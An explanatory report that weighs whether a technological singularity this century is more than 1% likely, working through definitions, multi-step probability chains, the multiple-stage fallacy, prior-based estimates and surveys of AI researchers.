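# Is the chance of a technological singularity this century greater than one percent?

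## What is the claim about a one percent chance, and what counts as a singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines far more capable than people change the world so fast and so much that nobody living before it could foresee human affairs afterward. Most versions of the idea start with artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people at intellectual work and then helps design its own successors. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued for about sixty years over whether this could happen. In 2013 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added two numbers to the argument.

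Tegmark wrote *Life As We Know It* for Edge, a website whose editor, John Brockman, asked a group of scientists and writers one question each year. That year's question was what people should be worried about. Tegmark compared the Earth to a spaceship whose crew, by his estimate, spent less than a millionth of its resources on keeping the ship safe. He had little doubt that machines could come to outthink people, because a brain is an arrangement of particles and no law of physics rules out a better arrangement. He took no position on when this would happen, noting that many experts were sceptical while others expected it by 2030. He was more confident about the consequences. Whoever controlled such machines would outwit financial markets, human inventors and human leaders, and the result might be a cure for most of our problems, even mortality, or the loss of everything people care about.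 He concluded that "if there's even a 1% chance that there'll be a singularity in our lifetime", it would be a reasonable precaution to spend "at least 1% of our GDP" on studying the matter and deciding what to do.

Tegmark's rule is conditional. He did not claim that the chance is 1%, and he gave no method for finding it. He also did not claim that a singularity would be bad; part of the money was for working out whether to want one. Nor did he explain why a 1% chance should call for spending 1% of output rather than a tenth of that or ten times as much. Getting from a probability to a share of output takes assumptions about what research can achieve and what lives are worth. Governments do put a dollar value on small cuts in the risk of death (the "value of a statistical life", about $10 million per life in the United States), and the economist Charles Jones has since built a model of spending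 on AI risk around that kind of figure.

### What one percent of GDP comes to

Edge reposted an article headlined *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"*. Its writer doubted both superhuman AI and the uploading of minds, and sided with the novelist Bruce Sterling, who had told Edge (2013) that a singularity "has no business model".

The $400 billion is hard to reproduce. It is 1% of $40 trillion, which was more than twice the output of the United States in 2013 (roughly $17 trillion) and little more than half that of the world. World output averaged $73.8 trillion a year over 2008–17, according to the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) charts the IMF's October forecasts for current world output.

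| Whose GDP | Output around 2013 | 1% of it | Output in 2026 | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about $17 trillion | about $170 billion | $32.6 trillion | $326 billion |
| World | about $74 trillion | about $740 billion | $128 trillion | $1.28 trillion |

These figures are in nominal dollars, so part of the rise is inflation. Tegmark wrote "our GDP" without saying whose. His spaceship analogy suggests he meant the world's, though an American reader might well think of the American economy, and the two differ by a factor of about four. On either reading, he was asking for a more than ten-thousandfold increase, from less than a millionth of resources to 1%. The millionth was his figure for all the dangers to the ship together.

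### Where the idea comes from

John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of thought about AI and human survival. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological meaning to the mathematical one, with the rate of progress as the function.

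A quantity can approach infinity at a finite date only if its percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If a quantity x grows at the rate kx², for example, then x = 1/(k(T − t)), which passes every bound as the time t approaches the date T. Under ordinary exponential growth, the percentage rate is constant, so something that doubles every two years is enormous after a century but still finite on every date. No physical process can grow without bound in a finite time, so the name "singularity" is best read as a claim that the forecaster's equations stop being useful at some point before T.

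The argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". "Unquestionably" is too strong, because each round of design might be harder than the last, so that the gains shrink instead of compounding. Much depends on what economists would call the returns to research effort, meaning how much further progress more research produces as ideas become harder to find. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

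Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word in a 1993 essay. He adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and focused on what people could not know about its aftermath, including the possible "physical extinction of the human race". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his optimistic prediction that people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines they have made.

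Good's predicted date has passed. Vinge's window ends in about four years, and Kurzweil's first date is three years away. The astronomer Martin Rees once placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Burden et al. consider that scepticism reasonable for its time, when the whole subject was speculation with no formal framework or observations to support it.

### Four events under one word

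These writers were not all describing the same thing, and much of the disagreement over how likely a singularity is comes from this.

The simplest event that could count as a singularity is the arrival of superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The definition covers only what machines can do, so AI that took eighty years of human engineering to build would still qualify.

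Good's event is a process. AI improves AI, and the improvement feeds on itself until the machines are far beyond their makers.

The economist Robin Hanson focuses on economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expects a break with the past more dramatic than the ones that farming and industry brought. He thinks machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher" would be enough to cause it, so his version of the singularity doesn't require superintelligence.

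Finally, Vinge emphasizes a future that nobody can foresee. Whether a future fits this definition depends partly on who is trying to foresee it. Hanson remarks that the modern economy would stupefy a Roman merchant, yet few people would say that a singularity separates us from Rome, since the change took two thousand years. The definition is too broad unless it includes a condition about speed.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the main definitions conflict. For instance, Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, while Vinge holds that prediction fails at that point.

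Two recent claims that the singularity has begun show why the definition matters. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", though he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told the IMF that the singularity had begun that year. If the word means an explosion of economic growth, they are wrong so far. American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, by the first estimate in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026), and the IMF expected world growth of 3.1% for the year, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If the word means something about AI improving AI, the matter cannot be settled with growth figures, because technology and measured output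 can diverge for a long time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's expectations with American growth from 2002 to 2024 and finds no break in the trend. Growth passed 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, which the report attributes to the housing bubble and the recovery from the pandemic respectively.

So a person can consistently give the four events quite different probabilities. Suppose an engineer puts 60% on superhuman AI existing by the end of 2100, 15% on an explosion of self-improvement, 20% on an explosion of growth, and 50% on a world that nobody alive today could have foreseen. An event cannot be more probable than something it entails. An explosion of self-improvement that carries machines far past people entails superhuman machines, so her 15% for the explosion must not exceed her 60% for superhuman AI, and it doesn't. Explosive growth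 entails neither of the first two events, if Hanson is right, and an unforeseeable world might come about through war or disease. Her four numbers don't determine the chance that self-improvement and growth both explode, which could be anything from zero to 15%, depending on how likely she thinks the first is to lead to the second.

### The definition used from here on

From here on, a singularity means that human-level AI arrives, it rapidly improves itself or its successors far beyond that level, and the result transforms the world. All three have to happen before 2101.

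Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some expert surveys use much harder tests for this than others, and the dates they collect vary accordingly. "Rapidly" has no precise cutoff, but going from human level to superintelligence in a few years would clearly count, while half a century of steady gains clearly would not. The transformation of the world could be Hanson's explosion of growth or a disaster that destroyed the economy. A superintelligence that proved theorems while daily life went on much as before would not count as a singularity.

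Mind uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. It is not part of the definition of a singularity. The $400 billion article expresses doubt about both uploading and superhuman AI, but someone can expect superhuman AI even if they think uploading is impossible.

This definition is demanding, since each added condition can only lower the probability. Altman's smooth exponential might not meet it, and Hanson's growth singularity would meet it only if the machines also far exceeded human level.

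The deadline matters as well. Tegmark's "in our lifetime" sets no date. He was in his mid-forties in 2013, so for readers his age the phrase reached to about 2050, while for a child born that year it might reach past 2100. "Within 100 years" is a definite span, but its end date depends on when the phrase is used. It ended in 2113 when Tegmark wrote and ends in 2126 now. "This century" ends on 31 December 2100, about 74 years from now. If the yearly chance is constant and adds up to 1% over 40 years, the chance over 74 years is 1 − 0.99^(74/40), or about 1.8%, and over 100 years it is about 2.5%. The yearly chance is surely not constant, but a longer window can never make an event less likely. Anyone who accepts Tegmark's 1% for a middle-aged reader's lifetime must therefore accept at least 1% for the century, though the reverse doesn't hold.

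### What a probability means here

The 1% has to be a subjective probability because nobody can look up how often singularities have happened. A subjective probability measures how confident a person is, given what she knows.

Suppose a woman is taking a bus to the station to catch a train, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the bus will run late. She can check that number by imagining a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the bus is late, and the second if she draws a red ball from a bag with 20 red balls among 100. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, 20% is her probability. She also thinks that if the bus is late, she will miss the train half the time. That 50% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened, written p(miss|late). Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.5, a 10% chance that the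 bus is late and she misses the train. If she would also miss it 5% of the time when the bus is punctual, that adds 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, so her total chance of missing the train is 14%. The 50%, the 10% and the 14% are probabilities of different things, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The bus passenger can check her forecasts by keeping a diary. If the bus runs late on about one in five of the mornings to which she gave a 20% chance of lateness, her forecasts are well calibrated. She can also start from a reference class, a set of past mornings that resemble this one, though wet mornings and Mondays may give her different starting points. A forecaster of the singularity mostly lacks both aids. A singularity happens once or not at all, so there is no record of past ones, and people disagree about what it resembles. Hanson uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while a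 sceptic might prefer the predicted dates for thinking machines that have passed unfulfilled, including Good's. Even scoring old predictions is contentious. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil scored his own at 86% in 2010 and that some independent estimates were much lower.

A figure such as 1% can still be meaningful, but it should come with the reasons for it. It also helps to break the figure into parts that people can argue about separately.

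### Three probabilities to keep apart

Write H for the arrival of human-level AI before 2101, S for a singularity as defined above, and C for that singularity being a catastrophe. The gravest catastrophes fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. There can be no S without H on this definition, so

p(S) = p(H) × p(S|H),

and the chance of a singularity that is also a catastrophe is

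p(H) × p(S|H) × p(C|S).

If human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, a 10% chance of then leading to a singularity, and that singularity a 20% chance of being catastrophic (figures chosen only to make the arithmetic easy), then the chance of a singularity is 5% and the chance of a catastrophic one is 1%. Someone with these views who was asked by a friend how likely "all this AI business" was could honestly answer 50%, 5% or 1%.

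People often disagree about only one factor. Vinge and Kurzweil both expected a singularity within decades but disagreed about C, which Vinge feared and Kurzweil largely did not. Someone could also be nearly certain of H but doubt S, because machines as good as people need not quickly lead to far better ones. AI might also do great harm without any singularity, for example through misuse of much weaker systems, and none of the three factors covers that harm.

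Tegmark's threshold applies to p(S). A high p(C|S) would strengthen the case for spending the money, but his rule does not require one. In 2013 he thought people were nowhere near consensus on whether to work for a singularity or against it, and the 1% of GDP was partly meant for finding out which they should do.

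## What chance results from breaking the singularity into steps?

The physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen split Vinge's singularity into three events in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, written about two years before Tegmark's essay. Event A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. Event B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until they are far beyond people. Event T is that this transforms the world. Nielsen calls the third event C, but this report already uses C for catastrophe.

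T cannot happen without B, or B without A, so

p(T) = p(T|B) × p(B|A) × p(A).

This holds whether or not the events are related, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Event A is the arrival of human-level AI by a date slightly later than 2100. The product of the other two factors is p(S|H), the chance that a singularity follows.

### Nielsen's ranges

Nielsen asked what probabilities a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable enthusiast could defend, given that even experts don't understand brains or machine intelligence very well. He then asked the same about people with more moderate views. He gave no estimate of his own.

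| Event | Lowest reasonable | Highest reasonable | Moderate low | Moderate high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Transformation of the world, given self-improvement | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.2% | 73% | 1.2% | 51% |

Nielsen would have a hard time taking seriously anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance, because such a person would need an insight into human thought that he believed nobody had. He thought 99% left too little room for an undiscovered obstacle or for a collapse of civilization, to which he gave at least a few percent. He set a higher minimum, 20%, for the chance that superintelligent machines would transform the world. He kept it that low to allow for sceptics who think that such machines might take no interest in people, or that a shortage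 of clever ideas is not what holds civilization back. One reader thought even 20% too low, since superintelligent machines could hardly leave the world as it was, and suggested 50%. Nielsen found this plausible, and it would raise the overall minimum to 0.5%.

If a person gives all three steps the same probability, the product passes 1% when that probability reaches about 22%. To stay below 1%, she must be fairly doubtful about every step or very doubtful about one. For example, giving two steps 80% and the third 1.5% results in a product of 0.96%.

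### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain of steps and arrives at a much lower number. The paper was an entry in a contest on the future of AI held by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI of roughly human ability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, for $25 an hour or less, and they required it to be in large-scale use by 2043. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by that year between about 10% and 45%.

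Each probability in their chain assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
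| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

Running cost lowers the product for 2043 more than any other step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. AI could still be cheap enough if its software needed far less computation than a brain. They were very unsure how much it would need, with an 80% range from a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation to ten thousand times as much. Combining the hardware and software estimates gave them a 16% chance that AI would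 be cheap enough.

Treating both software steps as certain raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 1.7%. Treating the running-cost step as certain too raises it to 10.4%. The 0.4% estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much computation intelligence needs.

The chance also depends on the date. Their own rough calculation, using the same chain of steps, gives 41% by 2100, because there would be time to recover from a war or to build the factories. The "<1%" is for an earlier date, so quoting it as a forecast for the century seriously misrepresents their view.

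Transformative AGI isn't the same as a singularity. It requires robots and mass deployment, which human-level AI does not, but it doesn't require superintelligence or rapid self-improvement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected gradual change, as with the steam engine, which made it cheaper to mine the coal that ran steam engines without causing explosive economic growth. They did find it quite plausible that cheap, superhuman AI would speed up its own development. Since transformative AGI entails human-level AI, their 41% chance of transformative AGI this century implies at least a 41% chance of human-level AI. The chance of a singularity is then above 1% if human-level AI has more than a 1 in 41 chance of leading to one this century.

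None of the ten steps is complete as of October 2026, since no AI system yet does nearly all valuable work at any price. The question of running costs is still open even though language models are cheap, because the $25 limit applies to a machine that can replace a person at almost everything. The steps about war, pandemics and depressions remain open until the AI is built or the deadline passes.

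Some of the supporting evidence is now out of date, however. As part of their case, the two men listed 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive, 27 of which had already proved too optimistic. They thought AI drivers might not match people in cost and quality even by 2043. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has since opened driverless taxi services to the public in several American cities. That weakens the argument from self-driving, but driving is only one of the many tasks that transformative AGI would have to do.

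### Why more steps tend to give smaller numbers

For a chain of three equally likely steps to have a 1% chance overall, each step needs a probability of about 22%. With ten steps, each needs about 63%. A lower overall chance from adding steps is reasonable if the ten steps are real obstacles, but it is a mistake if the forecaster has only described the same three obstacles in more detail.

A commenter raised this problem with Nielsen by adding a step between self-improvement and transformation, in which the new intelligences care about the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. By Nielsen's standards, each half of the divided step seemed to deserve a probability of at least 0.2. The minimum for the pair is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the minimum for the whole chain falls from 0.2% to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.04%, without any new evidence about AI.

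Nielsen replied that dividing a step doesn't change the overall chance if the person's estimates are consistent. Someone who gave the undivided step at least 0.2 must give its halves numbers that multiply to at least 0.2, such as 0.45 each. He also recombined the steps in the commenter's longer chains. One chain implied that if people designed a working AI, there was a 99% chance they would never implement it, which Nielsen did not think anyone could reasonably believe.

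He was right about the arithmetic, but his own minimum of 0.2% has a weakness, because it depends partly on his choice of three steps. He set the floors on the grounds that nobody knows enough to go lower. The same reasoning would justify a 10% floor for the singularity taken as a single event, which would make the minimum 10%. With six steps, each with a floor of 10%, the minimum would be one in a million.

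*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of errors of this sort, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. They also overlook other routes to the outcome. His main complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities, because they fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had succeeded.

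Suppose an engineer thinks that human-level AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. If it is hard, each has a 20% chance. She would give any single step, considered alone, a 55% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives about 0.25%. The correct answer is about 17%, because there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy, and in that case all ten steps succeed with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. After nine steps have succeeded, she should be almost certain that the problem is easy and give the tenth step about a 90% chance.

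The statistician Nate Silver seems to have made this mistake in 2015 when he estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, an example Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also discuss. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong. But the reasoning was poor, because a candidate who had survived five stages would have been much stronger than Silver had thought at the start.

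Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided the error. They assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world of 2023. They also thought such a world would be more likely to go to war, since a power losing its markets and military standing might attack. Taking earlier successes into account can therefore lower a later probability as well as raise it. It is hard to say whether they adjusted enough. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that cheap AGI and good robots already exist, which would create an enormous incentive to build, but they worried that the machines might still need roughly a billion silicon wafers.

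A chain also gives too low a number if there is a way around one of its steps. If one method has a 40% chance of making AI learn faster than people and a second, unrelated method has a 30% chance, the step has a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared technological development to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block many of the paths, but one clear path is enough. They therefore described most of their steps in general terms, and suggested that readers who think AI could transform the economy without robots should set that step to 100%. Listing many routes can lead to the opposite mistake. Someone who cautiously gives each of ten independent routes to a singularity a 5% chance ends up with a total of 40%.

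Multiplying is still valid if all the steps are necessary and each probability assumes the steps before it, because the product is then the probability that they all happen. Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's calculations an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The calculation was about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He had also wanted a high number, and would have signed up for cryonics if he had got one.

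He pointed out that businesses forecast sales in the same way, from the share of customers who pass from each stage to the next, and do much better than by guessing the total. But a business can count the customers who reach each stage, so it finds out when one of its rates is wrong. No such count exists for steps like building enough chips once AGI has been invented. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

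### How sure must someone be to go below one percent?

A person who gives human-level AI a 50% chance this century but puts the singularity below 1% must think there is less than a 2% chance that human-level AI would lead to a singularity. Many critics think the chance is even lower, and some dismiss the idea entirely.

The usual objection to such confidence comes from research on calibration. Nielsen mentions an experiment from 1960 in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. On true-or-false trivia questions, people who claim to be 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time, and people who claim a one in a million chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time.

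Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million is in effect claiming that they could make a million forecasts of similar difficulty and get only about one wrong. Their estimate also limits the probability of every route to human-level AI, including routes they may never have considered. For example, if there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone alive today, and a 1% chance that those people would then build human-level AI, this route alone has a probability of one in ten thousand, a hundred times their estimate.

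This is a strong argument against one in a million, but a much weaker one against 0.5%. To justify 0.5%, a forecaster has to be right on about 199 of every 200 comparable questions, and the record of failed predictions about self-driving cars suggests that people who doubt a dramatic technology will arrive by a given date are often right. Such doubts can also be wrong, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall a 1920 *New York Times* editorial which held that rockets could not work in space because there was nothing to push against. Trivia questions are also an imperfect guide, because a true-or-false question has only two possible answers, while a specific claim about the future may be one of many possibilities.

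A reader of Nielsen's article worried that his approach would give respectable probabilities to "tea-cups in the sky" because nobody has much information about them. The phrase alludes to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of an orbiting teapot whose existence nobody could disprove. If ignorance guarantees a probability of at least 10%, then the teapot's existence must also have a probability of at least 10%.

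Nielsen answered that people know quite a lot about teapots. He thought an astronaut might well have taken a teacup into orbit around the Earth as a joke, which was unlikely but far more probable than one in a million. He considered a lottery ticket a better bet than a teapot in orbit around Saturn, because the teapot would have to travel on one of the very few spacecraft sent there, and engineers who track a craft's weight closely would notice it before launch or when the craft manoeuvred.

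His answer explains that we can justify a very small probability by knowing how something would have to happen and why it almost certainly didn't. This doesn't fully justify his minimum probabilities for the singularity, because not knowing of an obstacle is a poor reason for choosing 10% over 2%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate the problem with a 20-sided die that someone has weighted in an unknown way. A person could start at 50% for rolling a 20, because it either happens or it doesn't, but 5% seems more sensible. They then listed 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which suggests a starting point of 9%. They admit that reversing the two lists would have suggested 91%. The starting point depends entirely on the choice of list, so it can't serve as evidence for anyone's estimate.

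*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, makes a more ambitious case for tiny probabilities. It objects to giving every unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance. Twenty fair coins all land heads less than once in a million attempts, and forty less than once in a trillion. Probabilities can also be extreme in much more complicated systems, such as large networks whose points are joined at random. A path that visits every point exactly once almost certainly exists if there are enough links and almost certainly doesn't if there are too few, with only a narrow range in between. The essay also argues that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has run into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence.

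The mathematics is sound, but thresholds push probabilities towards one as well as towards zero. A forecaster who does not know which side of the threshold the world is on should be just as unsure of the outcome. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI research is on the side where self-improvement takes off, her probability of takeoff is about 5%, however sharp the threshold. The historical argument is better evidence, because it gives a reason to think the world is on the side where progress slows. One reader of the essay replied that history also includes *Homo sapiens*, who were cleverer than the other human species and outlived them all.

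Very small probabilities also seldom survive scrutiny because the model that produced them may be wrong. Suppose someone accepts the ten-step chain's estimate of 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain is badly wrong, in which case she would put the probability at 20%. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%, and most of it comes from the chance that the chain is wrong. From the New World rejects this kind of adjustment unless the doubter can point to contrary evidence or a definite flaw. That seems too strict for a chain whose most important step is, by its authors' own account, very uncertain.

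### Who has to prove what

Many people's first reaction to a forecast like this is that it is too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had that reaction himself and tried to turn it into numbers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he suggests that "too wild" usually means that some simple way of looking at a claim makes it very improbable. For example, a founder may have excellent reasons to think that her company will be the next Google, but almost none of the huge number of start-ups become Google. Her listener should therefore start from a very low probability, which her reasons have to overcome.

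Karnofsky's simplest starting point for AI is that most centuries can't be the most important one. If humanity's past and future together span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the chance that this is the most important would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He thinks the lower figures ignore too much, including that technology has advanced quickly for only a tiny part of human history and that the programmable computer is less than a century old. Before considering any details about AI, he settles on a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 that a stable civilization will begin spreading across the galaxy in any given century.

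A probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 999 to 1 against. To meet the burden of proof for raising it to 1%, or 99 to 1 against, a person needs evidence about ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Karnofsky estimates about a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress will arrive by 2100. If it does, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance of the galactic civilization. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least one in six. Raising 1 in 1,000 to one in six takes evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

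A galactic civilization is a bigger event than a singularity, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a sceptic could start well below 1% and still need only quite modest evidence to reach it. Karnofsky also warns against setting the burden of proof too high. Some people may live in the most important century, and it would be a mistake to adopt a rule that made them deny it whatever they saw.

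Another approach starts from how long researchers have tried and failed to build human-level AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since heard only how much research people were doing and whether it had succeeded. He asks what this person should expect. Success here means building AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost.

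His method adapts a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for an event with an unknown but constant chance. After N failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 would be 1 in 66. But the rule also implies that someone in 1956 should have given success a 50% chance within the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

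Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that is 1/N, and n years have since failed, the chance for the next year is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v),

where v (usually 1) controls how quickly failures reduce the estimate. He looked at past technologies and research efforts, and settled on 1/300 as a central value. With N = 300 and n = 64, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing every year from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379, so the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 4%.

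The same calculation carried to 2100 gives an 18% chance of human-level AI (1 − 363/443). Six more years without it, from 2021 to 2026, would lower that only to 17%. The record of failure is too short to be strong evidence that human-level AI is nearly impossible.

Davidson got higher figures when he counted researchers or computing power instead of years, because both were growing fast. After he combined the versions and allowed a 10% initial chance that human-level AI is impossible, his central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

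The calendar-year version of the rule gives less than 1% by 2100, as seen from the start of 2021, only if N exceeds about 7,850. A sceptic would have had to think in 1956 that human-level AI would more likely than not take at least 7,800 years. Davidson thought an N above 3,000 would be difficult to justify, and an N of 3,000 gives about 2.5%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the method as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces human-level AI or doesn't. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the article objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning in AI research, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson argues that his choice of inputs matters much more than the assumption of repeated trials. He tested this with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances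 in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two, because someone who knows only that the work has gone on for decades can't tell how many steps remain, and there might be just one.

The more serious limit is that the person in isolation learns nothing about what AI systems can do. He would give the same answer whether the best program could play draughts or write other programs. The 20% chance of human-level AI is therefore a starting point, which anyone who has followed the field should adjust using a good deal of evidence. Even without that evidence, a 20% chance of human-level AI gives a 1% chance of a singularity if there is a 5% chance that one would follow. If the chance of human-level AI is 5%, Davidson's low figure, the chance that a singularity would follow must be 20% to give the same result.

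## What chances do surveys and forecasters give?

Since 2016, a research project called AI Impacts has been asking people who build and study AI systems what they expect. These people have far more evidence than Davidson's isolated forecaster. Their answers show whether a chance below 1% is a common view among people who know the field, and which of the steps they doubt. The answers are still opinions, so they can't settle how likely a singularity is.

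### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at the leading machine learning conferences and journals. It ran its latest survey in December 2024, so the answers predate any AI model released in 2025 or 2026. It released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

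The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and should consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this "a very high bar", since "every task" includes physical work. The bar is higher than for human-level AI as defined earlier, so the survey's dates should be somewhat later than dates for human-level AI. But respondents also have to assume that no major disruption, such as a war or collapse, interrupts science, which makes the dates earlier.

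Some respondents give the chance of success within a given number of years, and others give the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for every task | 50% year for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
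| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast date for every task changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

The last column comes from a separate question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. At least one answer must be wrong by decades, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large.

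Answers to the occupation question put the chance of human-level AI this century only slightly above 50%, while answers to the task question put it much higher. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines answers to both questions and estimates a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

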